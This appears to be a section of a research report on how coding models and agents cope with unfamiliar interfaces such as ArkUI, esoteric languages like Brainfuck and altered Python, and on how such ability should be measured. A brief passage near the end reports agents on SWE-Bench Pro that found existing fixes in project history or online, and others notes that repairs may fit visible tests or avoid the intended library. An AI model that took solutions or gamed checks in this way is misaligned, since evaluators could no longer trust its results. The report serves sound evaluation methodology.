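Willison's advice to return the error to the model works only if the model can use it. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Porting Declarative UI to HarmonyOS* by having models translate 100 Android and 100 iPhone screens into ArkUI, the toolkit for building screens on the HarmonyOS operating system. With up to five rounds of compiler feedback, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations that compiled rose from 26% to 85% for Android and from 25% to 95% for iPhone. For Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model, the share rose from 0% to only 20% for Android and 6% for iPhone.

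Doubling the limit to ten rounds hardly helped Qwen, fixing only 3 of the 80 remaining Android screens and 1 of the 94 remaining iPhone screens. By the fifth round, about half of the model's repairs were identical to the program it had just submitted, and 91% of the errors carried over from one round to the next. In 73–85% of the files, the number of errors rose at some point, because the model rewrote the whole file each time and sometimes brought back mistakes it had already fixed.

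Qwen quickly fixed the errors whose messages showed what to do. For example, if a program declares the same thing twice, the model can delete the line the compiler points to. But when Qwen used `FontWeight.SemiBold`, which ArkUI does not have, the compiler reported only that the name didn't exist. The Rust compiler in the `tinqueue` example suggested `open` in place of `new`, but ArkUI's messages offered no alternative. Errors from references to icons and other resources missing from the project even increased during repair, from 94 to 144 for Android and from 116 to 201 for iPhone.

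Zheng and colleagues then supplied the missing knowledge through a tool, ArkTrans, which builds an outline of each screen from ArkUI fragments that people have checked. It gives the model this outline, a worked example and a picture of the original screen. With ArkTrans, Qwen's first drafts for Android averaged 4.8 errors instead of 58.3. After repair, 70% of the Android screens and 64% of the iPhone screens compiled, compared with 32% and 23% without repair, so compiler feedback became useful once Qwen had enough information about ArkUI to fix the errors.

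A loop can also fail to converge because each repair breaks something else, as in the two Idris exercises that GPT-5 never solved. A harness can easily detect when the model submits the same program again or the same set of errors recurs. At that point, a page of documentation or a working example is likely to help more than repeating the error message.

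## Do models learn an unfamiliar interface, or work around it with what they know?

In the HarmonyOS study, compiler errors hardly helped Qwen3.6-27B until a tool had supplied much of the ArkUI information it lacked. But in Idris, feedback enabled GPT-5 to solve nearly all the exercises. These results support different accounts of how models use feedback.

According to the first account, training coverage limits how well a model can use an interface. A model that has partly learned the interface can use an error message to correct a slip, but one that has seen almost nothing of it can't interpret the messages. The failure of small models even with perfect specifications in their prompts is consistent with this account. According to the second account, a model can learn a new interface much as a programmer does, by reading the manual, trying things and keeping what works, so low coverage makes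 the job slower but not impossible.

The accounts differ most about languages with very little training coverage. If coverage sets the limit, extra feedback should barely raise scores on these languages, but if models can learn, scores should rise with practice, and work on early tasks should help with later ones. Researchers have studied this kind of learning since at least 2023, when *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* tested whether GPT models could write proofs in Isabelle, a small and little-used language, from a description of its keywords. The most disputed recent results come from languages designed to be strange.

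### Easy problems in very strange languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, had models solve 80 short programming problems in five esoteric languages, which people invented as puzzles or jokes rather than for practical work. They first published the results in March 2026 and revised the paper in May. The table shows how many GitHub projects carry each language's tag, and the best score that any model achieved with any kind of prompt:

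| Language | How a program works | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Execution moves in four directions across a grid of characters | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions act on other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
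| Shakespeare | Characters in a play calculate by talking to each other | 11 | 2.5% |

The 80 problems range from printing "Hello World" to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, they and three other models (o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5) solved only problems from the easiest quarter, although every prompt contained the language's documentation. It is uncertain which models were tested, because the March version by Sharma and Chopra gives the same scores for the older GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.

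Brainfuck shows how hard an easy problem can become. Its commands `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, `+` and `-` change the cell's value by one, `,` reads a character, `.` prints one, and square brackets repeat the code between them until the current cell is zero. One problem is to add two integers, and a model's first attempt was

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

This program reads two characters into neighbouring cells, adds the second to the first and prints the result. If the input is `5 7`, the first two characters are the 5 and the space, which computers store as the codes 53 and 32. The program therefore prints character 85, a capital U. A correct program has to skip the space, turn the characters into numbers and print 12 as two characters. Because a cell holds only values from 0 to 255, the program also has to add larger numbers digit by digit. The tests include 999 + 1 and several negative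 numbers.

In the feedback version of the test, models could revise each program up to five times. After every attempt they saw the error messages, the test inputs, their own output and the correct output. The same tests decided the score, so the feedback gave models more help than usual. GPT-5.4 still solved only nine of the 80 problems in Befunge-98 and five in Brainfuck. Adding a second model to criticise the code, or planning the program first, did not improve the results.

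Sharma and Chopra also had models write eight independent programs for each problem, without feedback. GPT-5.4's score rose from 5.0% with one program to 8.8% with the best of eight in Befunge-98, and from 2.5% to 3.8% in Brainfuck. With feedback and at most six programs per problem, GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved one or two more problems in each of these languages than with eight independent attempts. Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 did at least as well with independent attempts. The differences are tiny, and the independent attempts used a higher temperature, but the results suggest that feedback helped the stronger models slightly more than extra attempts alone. No model solved a problem in Whitespace, or a medium or hard problem in any language, with either method.

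### Two kinds of failure

GPT-5.4's single-shot failures followed two patterns. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the interpreter (the software that runs the program) rejected only 15–20% of attempts as invalid code, while 35–60% ran to the end but gave a wrong answer. The model usually used the right method but made mistakes in the code, such as stopping one cell too early.

In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of attempts failed before they could run. In Shakespeare, characters spoke before entering the stage. In Whitespace, models added visible text, such as an English introduction, even when the prompt told them to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks.

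Sharma and Chopra link these patterns to training coverage. They think models can't learn the grammar of the rarest languages from documentation alone, and that models know the grammar of somewhat less rare languages but can't express an algorithm in them. The project counts don't quite fit this explanation, because Whitespace has more tagged projects than Befunge-98. The *EsoLang-Bench* project page also differs on Shakespeare, reporting that 59.2% of the errors occurred while the program was running. The kind of failure may depend more on the language's design than on how much code exists in it.

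Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The paper says that the examples did not reveal any answers, but an appendix lists them as problems from the test set. If so, a model that copied the three answers would have scored 3.75%, yet every model scored zero in Whitespace with examples in the prompt. Either the list is misleading or the models could not copy a short program correctly.

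In a workshop abstract, *EsoLang-Bench* interpreted the failure of examples to help as a sign that examples activate what a model learned in training and do not enable "genuine learning". The project page similarly attributed models' high Python scores to memorisation. The May revision more carefully describes the results as consistent with a lack of training data, and notes that proof would require an artificial language whose presence in the training data researchers could control.

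In the revision, Sharma and Chopra also respond to the objection that these languages are simply hard. They argue that difficulty alone can't explain single-digit scores, because AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and models write good Rust. But the olympiad results show only that models can solve hard problems in familiar notations, not that adding 999 and 1 in Brainfuck is easy. Sharma and Chopra themselves write that the strange syntax contributes more to the benchmark's difficulty than the scarcity of code does.

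They also report that one of them solved most of the problems using only the documentation from the prompts and an interpreter to check the programs. The documentation was therefore sufficient, but the models worked under tighter limits, since the author could presumably test a program more than six times.

### The same problems with a computer to work on

Coding agents had already done better in March. The project page for *EsoLang-Bench* reports that they scored about twice as high as models that only answered prompts, and that OpenAI's Codex reached 13.8% in Brainfuck. In June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six newer agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The table gives the percentage of the 80 problems solved:

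| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

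In two repetitions of the whole experiment, no agent's score in any language changed by more than two problems. The last model's name is again in doubt, because an appendix lists it under the identifier of the older Kimi K2 Thinking.

GPT-5.4 solved none of the Whitespace problems in the first study and all 80 in the second. If the May revision names the right model, it had no new training in between. The conditions, however, were very different:

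| | First study, with feedback | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs | One run per attempt, up to six attempts | Unlimited runs, with inputs the agent chooses |
| Files | None | A workspace that lasts for the whole session |
| Problems | A new conversation for each | All 80 in one session |
| Other tools | None | A file editor and a command line, including other programming languages |
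| Scoring | The last program | Up to three submissions |
| Test details | Inputs and correct outputs visible | Hidden |

The documentation seems to have changed too. A sample Shakespeare program in the first paper sets a value with the line "You are 72." The second study's reference card lists that line as invalid, because numbers have to be built from adjectives and nouns ("a big big cat" is 4). Incorrect instructions may therefore have caused some of the early failures in Shakespeare.

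### Writing Brainfuck in Python

The best agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing it by hand, an approach Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. The instructions did not suggest this approach.

Suppose a program has to move a number from cell 3 to cell 7. In Brainfuck, the programmer has to count every step between the cells. In Python, a short function can do the counting:

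```python
def move(source, target):
    goto(source)
    emit("[-")
    goto(target)
    emit("+")
    goto(source)
    emit("]")
```

Here `emit` adds text to the Brainfuck program, and `goto` adds the right number of `>` or `<` symbols and remembers the new position. Starting from cell 0, `move(3, 7)` produces

`>>>[->>>>+<<<<]`

This loop subtracts one from cell 3 and adds one to cell 7 until cell 3 reaches zero. With a few dozen functions like this, an agent can name cells, build up arithmetic from simple steps and think about the problem in Python. If a test fails, the agent corrects the function and regenerates the whole program.

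Opus 4.6 wrote its solutions to the first three Brainfuck problems directly in the language. For the fourth, adding two integers, its first submission was 1,884 characters long and failed. The version that succeeded was a 24,500-character program that a Python script generated. In a transcript from a session with looser rules, Opus 4.6 identified that its numbers were too large for a single cell and that it had not handled minus signs, and rewrote the script to store each digit separately.

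Opus 4.6 then kept using and extending this code. When it reached a problem about the least common multiple in the same transcript, it combined the functions it had already written for multiplication and the greatest common divisor, dividing before multiplying to keep the numbers small. On another problem, it rejected the textbook method because that required a text search, which is difficult in Brainfuck, and picked a clumsier method that its existing functions could handle.

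To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues required Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both also solved far fewer problems in Befunge-98. These drops probably somewhat overstate the generators' importance, because the researchers enforced the requirement by removing the agents' access to the command line, which also prevented other uses, such as running scripts to check answers.

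The agents didn't need Python in particular. The researchers had them write their Brainfuck generators in other languages and counted the solved problems:

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Rust | No generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |

### Advice, working code and more practice

The weaker agents could also have written generators. To see whether they merely lacked the idea, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based on Opus 4.6's sessions. It told them to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as separate digits, test edge cases and fix the generator rather than its output. In another condition, the agents also received a small collection of working Python code, without any solutions to the problems. These are the numbers of problems solved, out of 80:

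| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone barely helped. With the code, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck and overtook it in Befunge-98. So Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use the method once someone had built the basic tools, but struggled to build them on their own. Haiku 4.5 could not use the tools even when they were supplied.

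The Befunge-98 result is surprising because the code for that language was only a simulator for running programs, and the agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter. The simulator may have helped because it spelled out the language's rules in Python code that the agents could read, modify and use to follow a program step by step. If so, a familiar language again made an unfamiliar one easier to understand, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

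Allowing more test runs also helped only some agents. Sharma and colleagues limited the number of test runs per problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30, or left it unlimited. Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both languages as the limit rose. Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near its original score throughout. On the first 20 Befunge-98 problems, Opus 4.6 solved all 20 while producing about half as much text as Sonnet 4.6, so it did not do better simply by working longer.

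The experiments don't show how much the other changes contributed. For example, nobody has tested the agents with unlimited runs but a new workspace for each problem, which would show how much the growing collection of code helped.

### Did the agents learn the languages?

The best evidence that agents work around an unfamiliar language is how much worse they did when generators were banned. Opus 4.6 lost more than half of its Brainfuck solutions, and GPT-5.4 lost nearly two thirds, when they had to write the language themselves. Their success had depended partly on their skill in Python, JavaScript and Rust, which the training data covers very well.

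But a generator works only if its author understands the language it produces. The `move` function above is correct because a Brainfuck loop stops when the current cell reaches zero and because the code returns to the source cell before each check. A model that had misunderstood either rule would generate thousands of characters of broken code. The generator does the counting, which is tedious for people too, and programmers have used compilers for the same reason since the 1950s.

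Even without generators, the agents did much better than the models in the first study. GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems by writing Brainfuck directly, compared with five when it had six attempts and no tools.

Shakespeare is even stronger evidence of learning, because the best agents generally wrote its programs directly. It is the rarest of the languages, with 11 tagged projects, yet GPT-5.4 went from two solved problems to 80. Poor documentation may explain some of the earlier failures, but 11 projects seem unlikely to have taught the model enough to explain the later success. Sharma and colleagues report on their project page that the ban on generators made little difference in Shakespeare or Whitespace, and that agents solved both without generators. The paper's appendix contradicts the second claim for Whitespace, since Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line generator before attempting the first problem.

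The models may have seen these languages in training. Brainfuck is famous among programmers, and people have published programs in it and tools that generate it, so an agent that builds a Brainfuck generator may be reproducing one from its training data. Sharma and colleagues say they can't inspect the training data, and they don't claim that the languages were absent from it.

The gap between strong and weak agents is also hard to explain by training data coverage. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 come from the same company and probably trained on much the same public code in these languages, yet Opus 4.6 solved 16 times as many Brainfuck problems. The difference seems to come from how well each model can test an idea, find the cause of a failure and build something reusable.

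Coverage of related languages probably matters more than coverage of the language itself. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on languages including Pyth and Minipy, both based on Python. The researchers had a model write solutions, checked them by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. Accuracy rose from 16.67% to 30.82% on one set of Pyth problems and from 51% to 65% on a set of Minipy problems. These gains of about 14 points are far larger than the 0.8 points from worked examples in EsoLang-Bench.

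Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to the resemblance to Python. Pyth doesn't look much like Python, but its parts correspond closely. The complete Pyth program

`sSQ`

adds up the numbers from 1 to a given number. `Q` is the input, `S` makes the list and `s` adds it up. A model that knows how to do this in Python has to learn only three new names, whereas in Brainfuck it would need a different way of doing arithmetic. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the studies used different models and problems, and the Pyth examples were chosen to resemble the task.

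Idris fits the same pattern. GitHub has roughly as many Idris projects as projects tagged Brainfuck, though the two counts use different methods. GPT-5 solved about 40% of the Idris exercises without any help, while the models in EsoLang-Bench solved less than 4% of the Brainfuck problems, even with worked examples. Idris closely resembles Haskell, a much more common language, while Brainfuck resembles almost no language that people use for work.

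The first account holds for single answers and short repair loops, and for weaker agents even with unlimited practice. Low coverage of a language was not a fixed limit for the strongest agents of early 2026, which learned its rules well enough to use them and relied on familiar languages where writing the unfamiliar one directly was slow and error-prone.

### How far esoteric languages resemble ordinary APIs

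Esoteric languages and ordinary APIs are difficult for nearly opposite reasons. All the rules of Brainfuck fit on a page, but combining its eight commands into a program thousands of characters long is hard. The numba-cuda library has hundreds of functions, but once a programmer has found the right ones, combining them is usually straightforward because library developers try to make their functions convenient. A model therefore struggles with a new library mainly because it lacks facts about it, and in these experiments the prompt already contained those facts.

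Brainfuck's interpreter also gives less useful feedback than Rust's compiler. Almost any sequence of Brainfuck commands is a valid program as long as the brackets match, so the interpreter rarely has anything specific to report, and it can't suggest a function or name an expected type. The small gains from feedback in the first study are therefore a poor guide to how much compiler messages can help a model use an unfamiliar library.

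Generating code from a familiar language would not reveal a missing fact either. Even a perfect knowledge of Rust would not tell a model that `tinqueue` needs a call to `commit`. Once an agent has discovered this, however, it can do something similar to what Opus 4.6 did in Brainfuck and put the knowledge into a function of its own:

```rust
fn add_job(folder: &Path, job: &str) {
    let mut queue = Queue::open("jobs", folder);
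    queue.push(job);
    queue.commit();
}
```

Later programs can call `add_job` without repeating the steps or omitting the last one. The experiments with helper code suggest that a saved working function like this could help another agent more than a written note about `commit`, at least if that agent is capable enough to use it.

Sharma and colleagues see esoteric languages as a stand-in for the internal languages, configuration formats and generated APIs that companies use but seldom publish. Esoteric languages are probably most like a company's own small language with strict rules and a short manual, since an agent can use Python to generate code in that language and run it until it works. They are less like a large private library with patchy documentation, where an agent would spend much of its effort finding out what the library contains. An agent also can't safely practise without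 limit on an interface that sends payments or controls a machine, as it can in Brainfuck.

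## How should ability be measured when the interface is unfamiliar?

GPT-5.4 solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any one esoteric language when it had the documentation and up to five rounds of feedback, but it averaged 99.7% as an agent that could run programs freely. Both figures may be accurate, but they measure different things, and someone who saw only one could easily misjudge what GPT-5.4 can do.

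### Recall, documentation and harness

A coding score can measure what a model recalls about an interface, what it can do when the prompt contains the documentation, or what it achieves in a harness with a stated budget of attempts, tokens or time. Each helps with a different decision:

| Quantity | What the model gets | A decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The task alone | Which libraries need documentation in the prompt |
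| Use of documentation | The task and the right pages | Whether a better manual or search tool would help |
| Result with a harness | Documentation, tools and a fixed budget | Whether to give the work to an agent, and how much to spend |

Testing a model on a private library without any documentation may seriously underestimate its ability to use that library. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than five times as many tasks when it worked as an agent with access to the files. A company that sees a model fail almost every task without documentation could therefore wrongly conclude that AI can't use its library. It could also make the opposite mistake by relying on an agent's score when its programmers will use a chat assistant that can't open files or run code.

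Scores on general coding tests are a poor substitute for any of the three. The six agents that Sharma and colleagues tested were within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from well-known Python projects, but 88 points apart in the esoteric languages. *GitChameleon 2.0*, the test of version-specific Python, reports that models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.68 (where 1 is perfect) with their scores on SWE-bench, but only 0.13 with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems.

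### How tests of unfamiliarity go stale

A library can be new to one generation of models and familiar to the next, so a test of learning gradually turns into a test of recall. *When LLMs Lag Behind* collected changes from library versions released after December 2023, by which time the tested models' knowledge had ended. Even the newest of those versions, such as PyTorch 2.7 and Keras 3.10, came out more than a year before the June 2026 cutoff of Anthropic's current models. A current model would probably score higher, but it would be hard to tell whether it had followed the documentation better or had seen the new functions in training.

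A model's familiarity with libraries fades gradually as their release dates approach its training cutoff. The models that Wang and colleagues tested usually chose library versions from well before their cutoffs, so a library released shortly before a cutoff may still be almost unfamiliar. The study's Stack Overflow questions date from 2020 to the end of 2025, partly so that some would be later than most of the models' training data. If every task has a date, researchers can compare a model's scores on either side of its cutoff. A sharp drop after the cutoff suggests that the earlier successes depended on recall.

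Researchers can also keep adding tasks, as LiveCodeBench does, or have agents write new libraries, as Orlanski and colleagues did. Keeping the tasks secret is only partly effective, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the tasks to the company that runs it, and some companies train on users' sessions if the settings allow it.

A test also loses its value when the best models solve nearly every task. On 1 September 2026, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

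*GitChameleon 2.0* avoids part of the problem by testing whether a model can pick the right version of a library, not whether it can learn a new one. Its 328 problems cover 26 Python libraries in versions from 2014 to 2023. One problem requires a violin plot in Seaborn 0.13.0 with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5. GPT-4o mini set `bw=1.5`, but Seaborn's developers had replaced `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

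The published scores date from July 2025 and roughly cover all three quantities. These are the percentages of problems on which a model's program passed the hidden tests:

| Model | Problem alone | With retrieved documentation | After an error from a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
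| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 61.3 |

OpenAI's o1 had the best score for a single answer without documentation, at 51.2%. The middle column probably understates how well the models can use documentation, because the search found only about half the relevant pages. The last column may overstate how well they learn from errors. In the Seaborn example, the failed check's error message includes the names of both new parameters. If the visible tests had similar messages, those messages revealed some of the answers.

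More tools did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48.8% of the problems inside Claude Code, where it could search the web and run commands, and it solved the same share when it gave a single answer.

The mix of problems also affects the score. These models did worst on new features and best on changes in behaviour, whereas the older models in the *RustEvo^2* study did worst on changes in behaviour. None of the models in the table is current, and newer scores don't seem to be available. The problems are public, so later models may have trained on them.

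### Changing the rules of a familiar interface

Researchers can also create an unfamiliar interface by altering a familiar one. The tasks stay the same, so researchers can compare scores before and after the change.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, invented a language called ThonPy, which is Python except that it numbers positions in lists and strings from one instead of zero. The expression `"qrstu"[4]` gives `u` in Python and `t` in ThonPy. The prompt explained the rule, and models then wrote programs for the 164 HumanEval problems. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 87.4% in Python and 68.2% in ThonPy.

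Many of these problems don't depend on how positions are numbered. On the 53 where the ordinary solution fails under the new rule, the drop was much larger:

| Model | Python | ThonPy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 25.1% |
| Claude 1.3 | 47.6% | 15.7% |
| PaLM-2 | 29.2% | 7.4% |

The two sets of averages imply that GPT-4's score also fell from about 90% to 81% on the other 111 problems, where the model could have given its usual answer. It may have applied the new rule where no change was needed.

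A model can also fail because it didn't understand the rule. Wu and colleagues tested for this with very simple expressions like the one above. GPT-4 evaluated 78.1% of them correctly under the new rule, but GPT-3.5 only 21.3%. GPT-4 therefore usually understood the rule but had trouble applying it in a longer program. GPT-3.5 often didn't understand the rule, so its low score on longer programs is weak evidence about its ability to apply it.

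A test that alters a familiar rule can underestimate or overestimate a model's ability to adapt. The altered task may be harder in itself, which makes the model look worse than it is. The altered rule may also have appeared in the training data, which makes the model look more adaptable than it is. For example, a test might number list elements from one instead of zero, but this is already standard in MATLAB and R.

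Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, swapped the names of two built-in Python functions:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Suppose the first line of a program swaps the names `len` and `print`, so that `print` measures length and `len` prints. The correct next line is then `len(print(x))`, although `print(len(x))` looks far more natural. One study made 1,000 such examples from functions on GitHub and compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct and incorrect versions. All the models, including GPT-3 and CodeGen, gave a higher probability to the incorrect version every time, and in some model families this preference was stronger in the larger models. When chat models had to choose between the two versions, the Claude models of the time were right in 10–18% of cases, and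 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in fewer than 4%.

Those models are more than three years old, and they could not run code. In real Python, the incorrect line prints `x` and then stops with a `TypeError`, so running it once would have exposed the mistake.

Newer studies make similar changes. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) either swaps the meanings of operators or replaces the operators with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in training data. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses replacement symbols that are each exactly one token, because models split the symbols of an earlier benchmark into several. Splitting a symbol could make the task harder for reasons unrelated to the language's rules.

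*When Names Disappear* (2025) replaced the meaningful names in programs, and nearly all models' performance fell by double digits. The paper also tested models on familiar programs with new inputs, and some, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, sometimes gave the output for the old input. This happened much less often when the names were replaced, so familiar names seem to trigger memorised answers.

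Renaming can lower a score for reasons other than memorisation. *ALIAS* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave. Renaming lowered its score by about a third, from 28.3% to 18.2%. In 78 of the tasks, the grader required a name that the description did not mention. A model could sometimes guess or recall the original name, but the new names were random, so the score on these tasks fell from 11.3% to zero, which accounts for nearly four fifths of the overall drop. On the 33 tasks that stated every name, the score fell by 7.3 points, which could be chance.

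An altered interface mainly tests whether a model can suppress a habit, while a newly written private library mainly tests whether the model can find and combine new facts. Altered interfaces are therefore probably a better guide to performance on libraries whose developers have changed a well-known function, but they may exaggerate the difficulty of an ordinary new library. Their advantage is that results can be compared with those on the original interface. A new library has no familiar counterpart of equal difficulty, and good tasks for it take a lot of work to write; Zhang and colleagues needed experienced programmers to write theirs.

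### Checking a table of results

Suppose some researchers test a model on 100 tasks for the private library `tinqueue` and announce that a repair loop raised its success rate from 14% to 81%. The loop returns compiler errors and then failures from a set of visible tests. In the condition with fresh attempts, the software keeps the first program that passes the visible tests. All the numbers are invented:

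| Condition | Programs allowed | Passed visible tests | Passed hidden tests | Passed hidden tests and called `tinqueue` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 1 | 14 | 12 | 4 |
| Documentation | 1 | 46 | 41 | 38 |
| Documentation, fresh attempts | 2 | 54 | 47 | 43 |
| Documentation, fresh attempts | 6 | 66 | 57 | 52 |
| Documentation, repair | 2 | 63 | 54 | 50 |
| Documentation, repair | 6 | 81 | 68 | 61 |

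**Ability should be measured with hidden tests.** The announced figures come from tests the model could see. On hidden tests, the rise is from 12% to 68%. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, the gap between visible and hidden results grew for every model that received errors from the visible tests, from 5.8 to 13.8 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Sharma and colleagues told their agents only how many of the six hidden tests a submission had passed, which makes it harder to fit a program to the tests.

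A test of ability should check that the program called the library, because some of the tasks can be solved without `tinqueue`. Counting only the programs that used it lowers the two figures to 4% and 61%. The check matters less to someone who just wants working software, for whom 68% may be the right number.

*GitChameleon 2.0* measures the share of programs that correctly call every function in the reference solution. After GPT-4.1 received the test errors, its success rate rose by 15 percentage points, but this share rose by only 1.5, from 46.8% to 48.3%. Many of the repairs may have avoided the intended function. Recording calls while a program runs is more reliable than searching its text for function names, because a name can appear without the function being called.

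Repair should be compared with the same number of fresh attempts. The rise from 4% to 61% combines three changes: documentation added 34 points, five more attempts added 14, and showing the model its earlier program and the errors added nine. With only 100 tasks, those nine points could be due to chance. On familiar Python tasks, comparisons like this have found little or no benefit from feedback, so a study that leaves out the fresh attempts can't attribute the gain to the error messages. The researchers should also report token counts, since repair prompts contain old code and error messages and usually use more tokens than fresh ones.

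Success rates should be reported at several limits on the number of attempts. The first repair raises the rate from 38% to 50%, and the other four together add only 11 points, so a company with a slow compiler might reasonably stop after one repair. The limit can also change a comparison between models, since extra test runs in the esoteric languages helped Claude Opus 4.6 but hardly helped Claude Haiku 4.5.

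**Results should include a description of the harness.** The invented table omits the model version, the tools the model had, and whether it could reach the internet. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of software upgrades, is a good example of fuller disclosure. It gives the experiment dates, the version numbers of all three harnesses, and the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks before answering.

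Small differences in the test set-up can greatly change a model's score. GPT-4.1 in an agent called Goose solved 55.5% of the *GitChameleon 2.0* problems when it received the full problem statement, but 19.2% when it received only the unfinished code and the library versions.

Even the number of tasks can differ between published scores for the same benchmark. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the others don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

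The description should also state what the agent could read. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that some agents found the existing fix in a project's stored history or searched for it online. The centre's engineers now hide the history until the agent finishes. In the invented study, an agent that found the researchers' own solutions on the machine could have passed every check in the table without learning anything about `tinqueue`.

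Sharma and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with another harness, OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as they had with the original harness, which makes it less likely that the original results came from a peculiarity of that harness.

### Eliciting a model's full ability

A low score shows that a model failed under particular conditions. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean the search for prompts, settings and tools that bring out the best a model can do. Wu and colleagues admit that a better prompt might close the gap they found, though they think this is unlikely. They also borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. People might also do badly under unfamiliar rules at first and adapt once they had time to think and revise. Wu and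 colleagues concede that their models may not have had enough time to do the same.

No single prompt suits every model. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, a prompt to reason step by step raised o3-mini's score from 45.1% to 50.9%, but lowered o1's from 51.2% to 41.2% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 44.2% to 24.1%. A study that used this prompt for every model would have badly underestimated GPT-4.1 mini.

One solution is to test each model at every available level of reasoning effort. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. Cognition runs each model five times at each level and reports the best average. This is fairer than testing at one arbitrary level, but picking the best of several noisy averages inflates the score. If five levels were equally good and each average had a standard error of 3 points, the highest would be about 3.5 points too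 high on average. Choosing the level on a separate set of tasks would avoid this.

Sharma and colleagues argue that tests should include the harness because people who use coding agents depend on its tools as well as on the model. But there are also good reasons to test without tools. Sharma and Chopra switched off web access and gave every model the same documentation through the same service, so differences in harness could not explain differences in score. An agent that generates its programs from Python, as the best ones did in Brainfuck, hasn't shown that it can write the unfamiliar language itself. For a similar reason, Wu and colleagues banned functions such as `rotate` when they asked models for programs that draw objects upside down. With `rotate`, a model could have drawn the object normally and turned it with one call.

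Tests without a harness are also easier to repeat, because a harness can change quickly. Claude Code went from version 2.1.113 to 2.1.126 during the *SWE-Chain* experiments, which took less than three weeks. But models can also become unavailable. Miceli-Barone and colleagues reported in 2023 that others could no longer repeat their Codex experiments without OpenAI's help.

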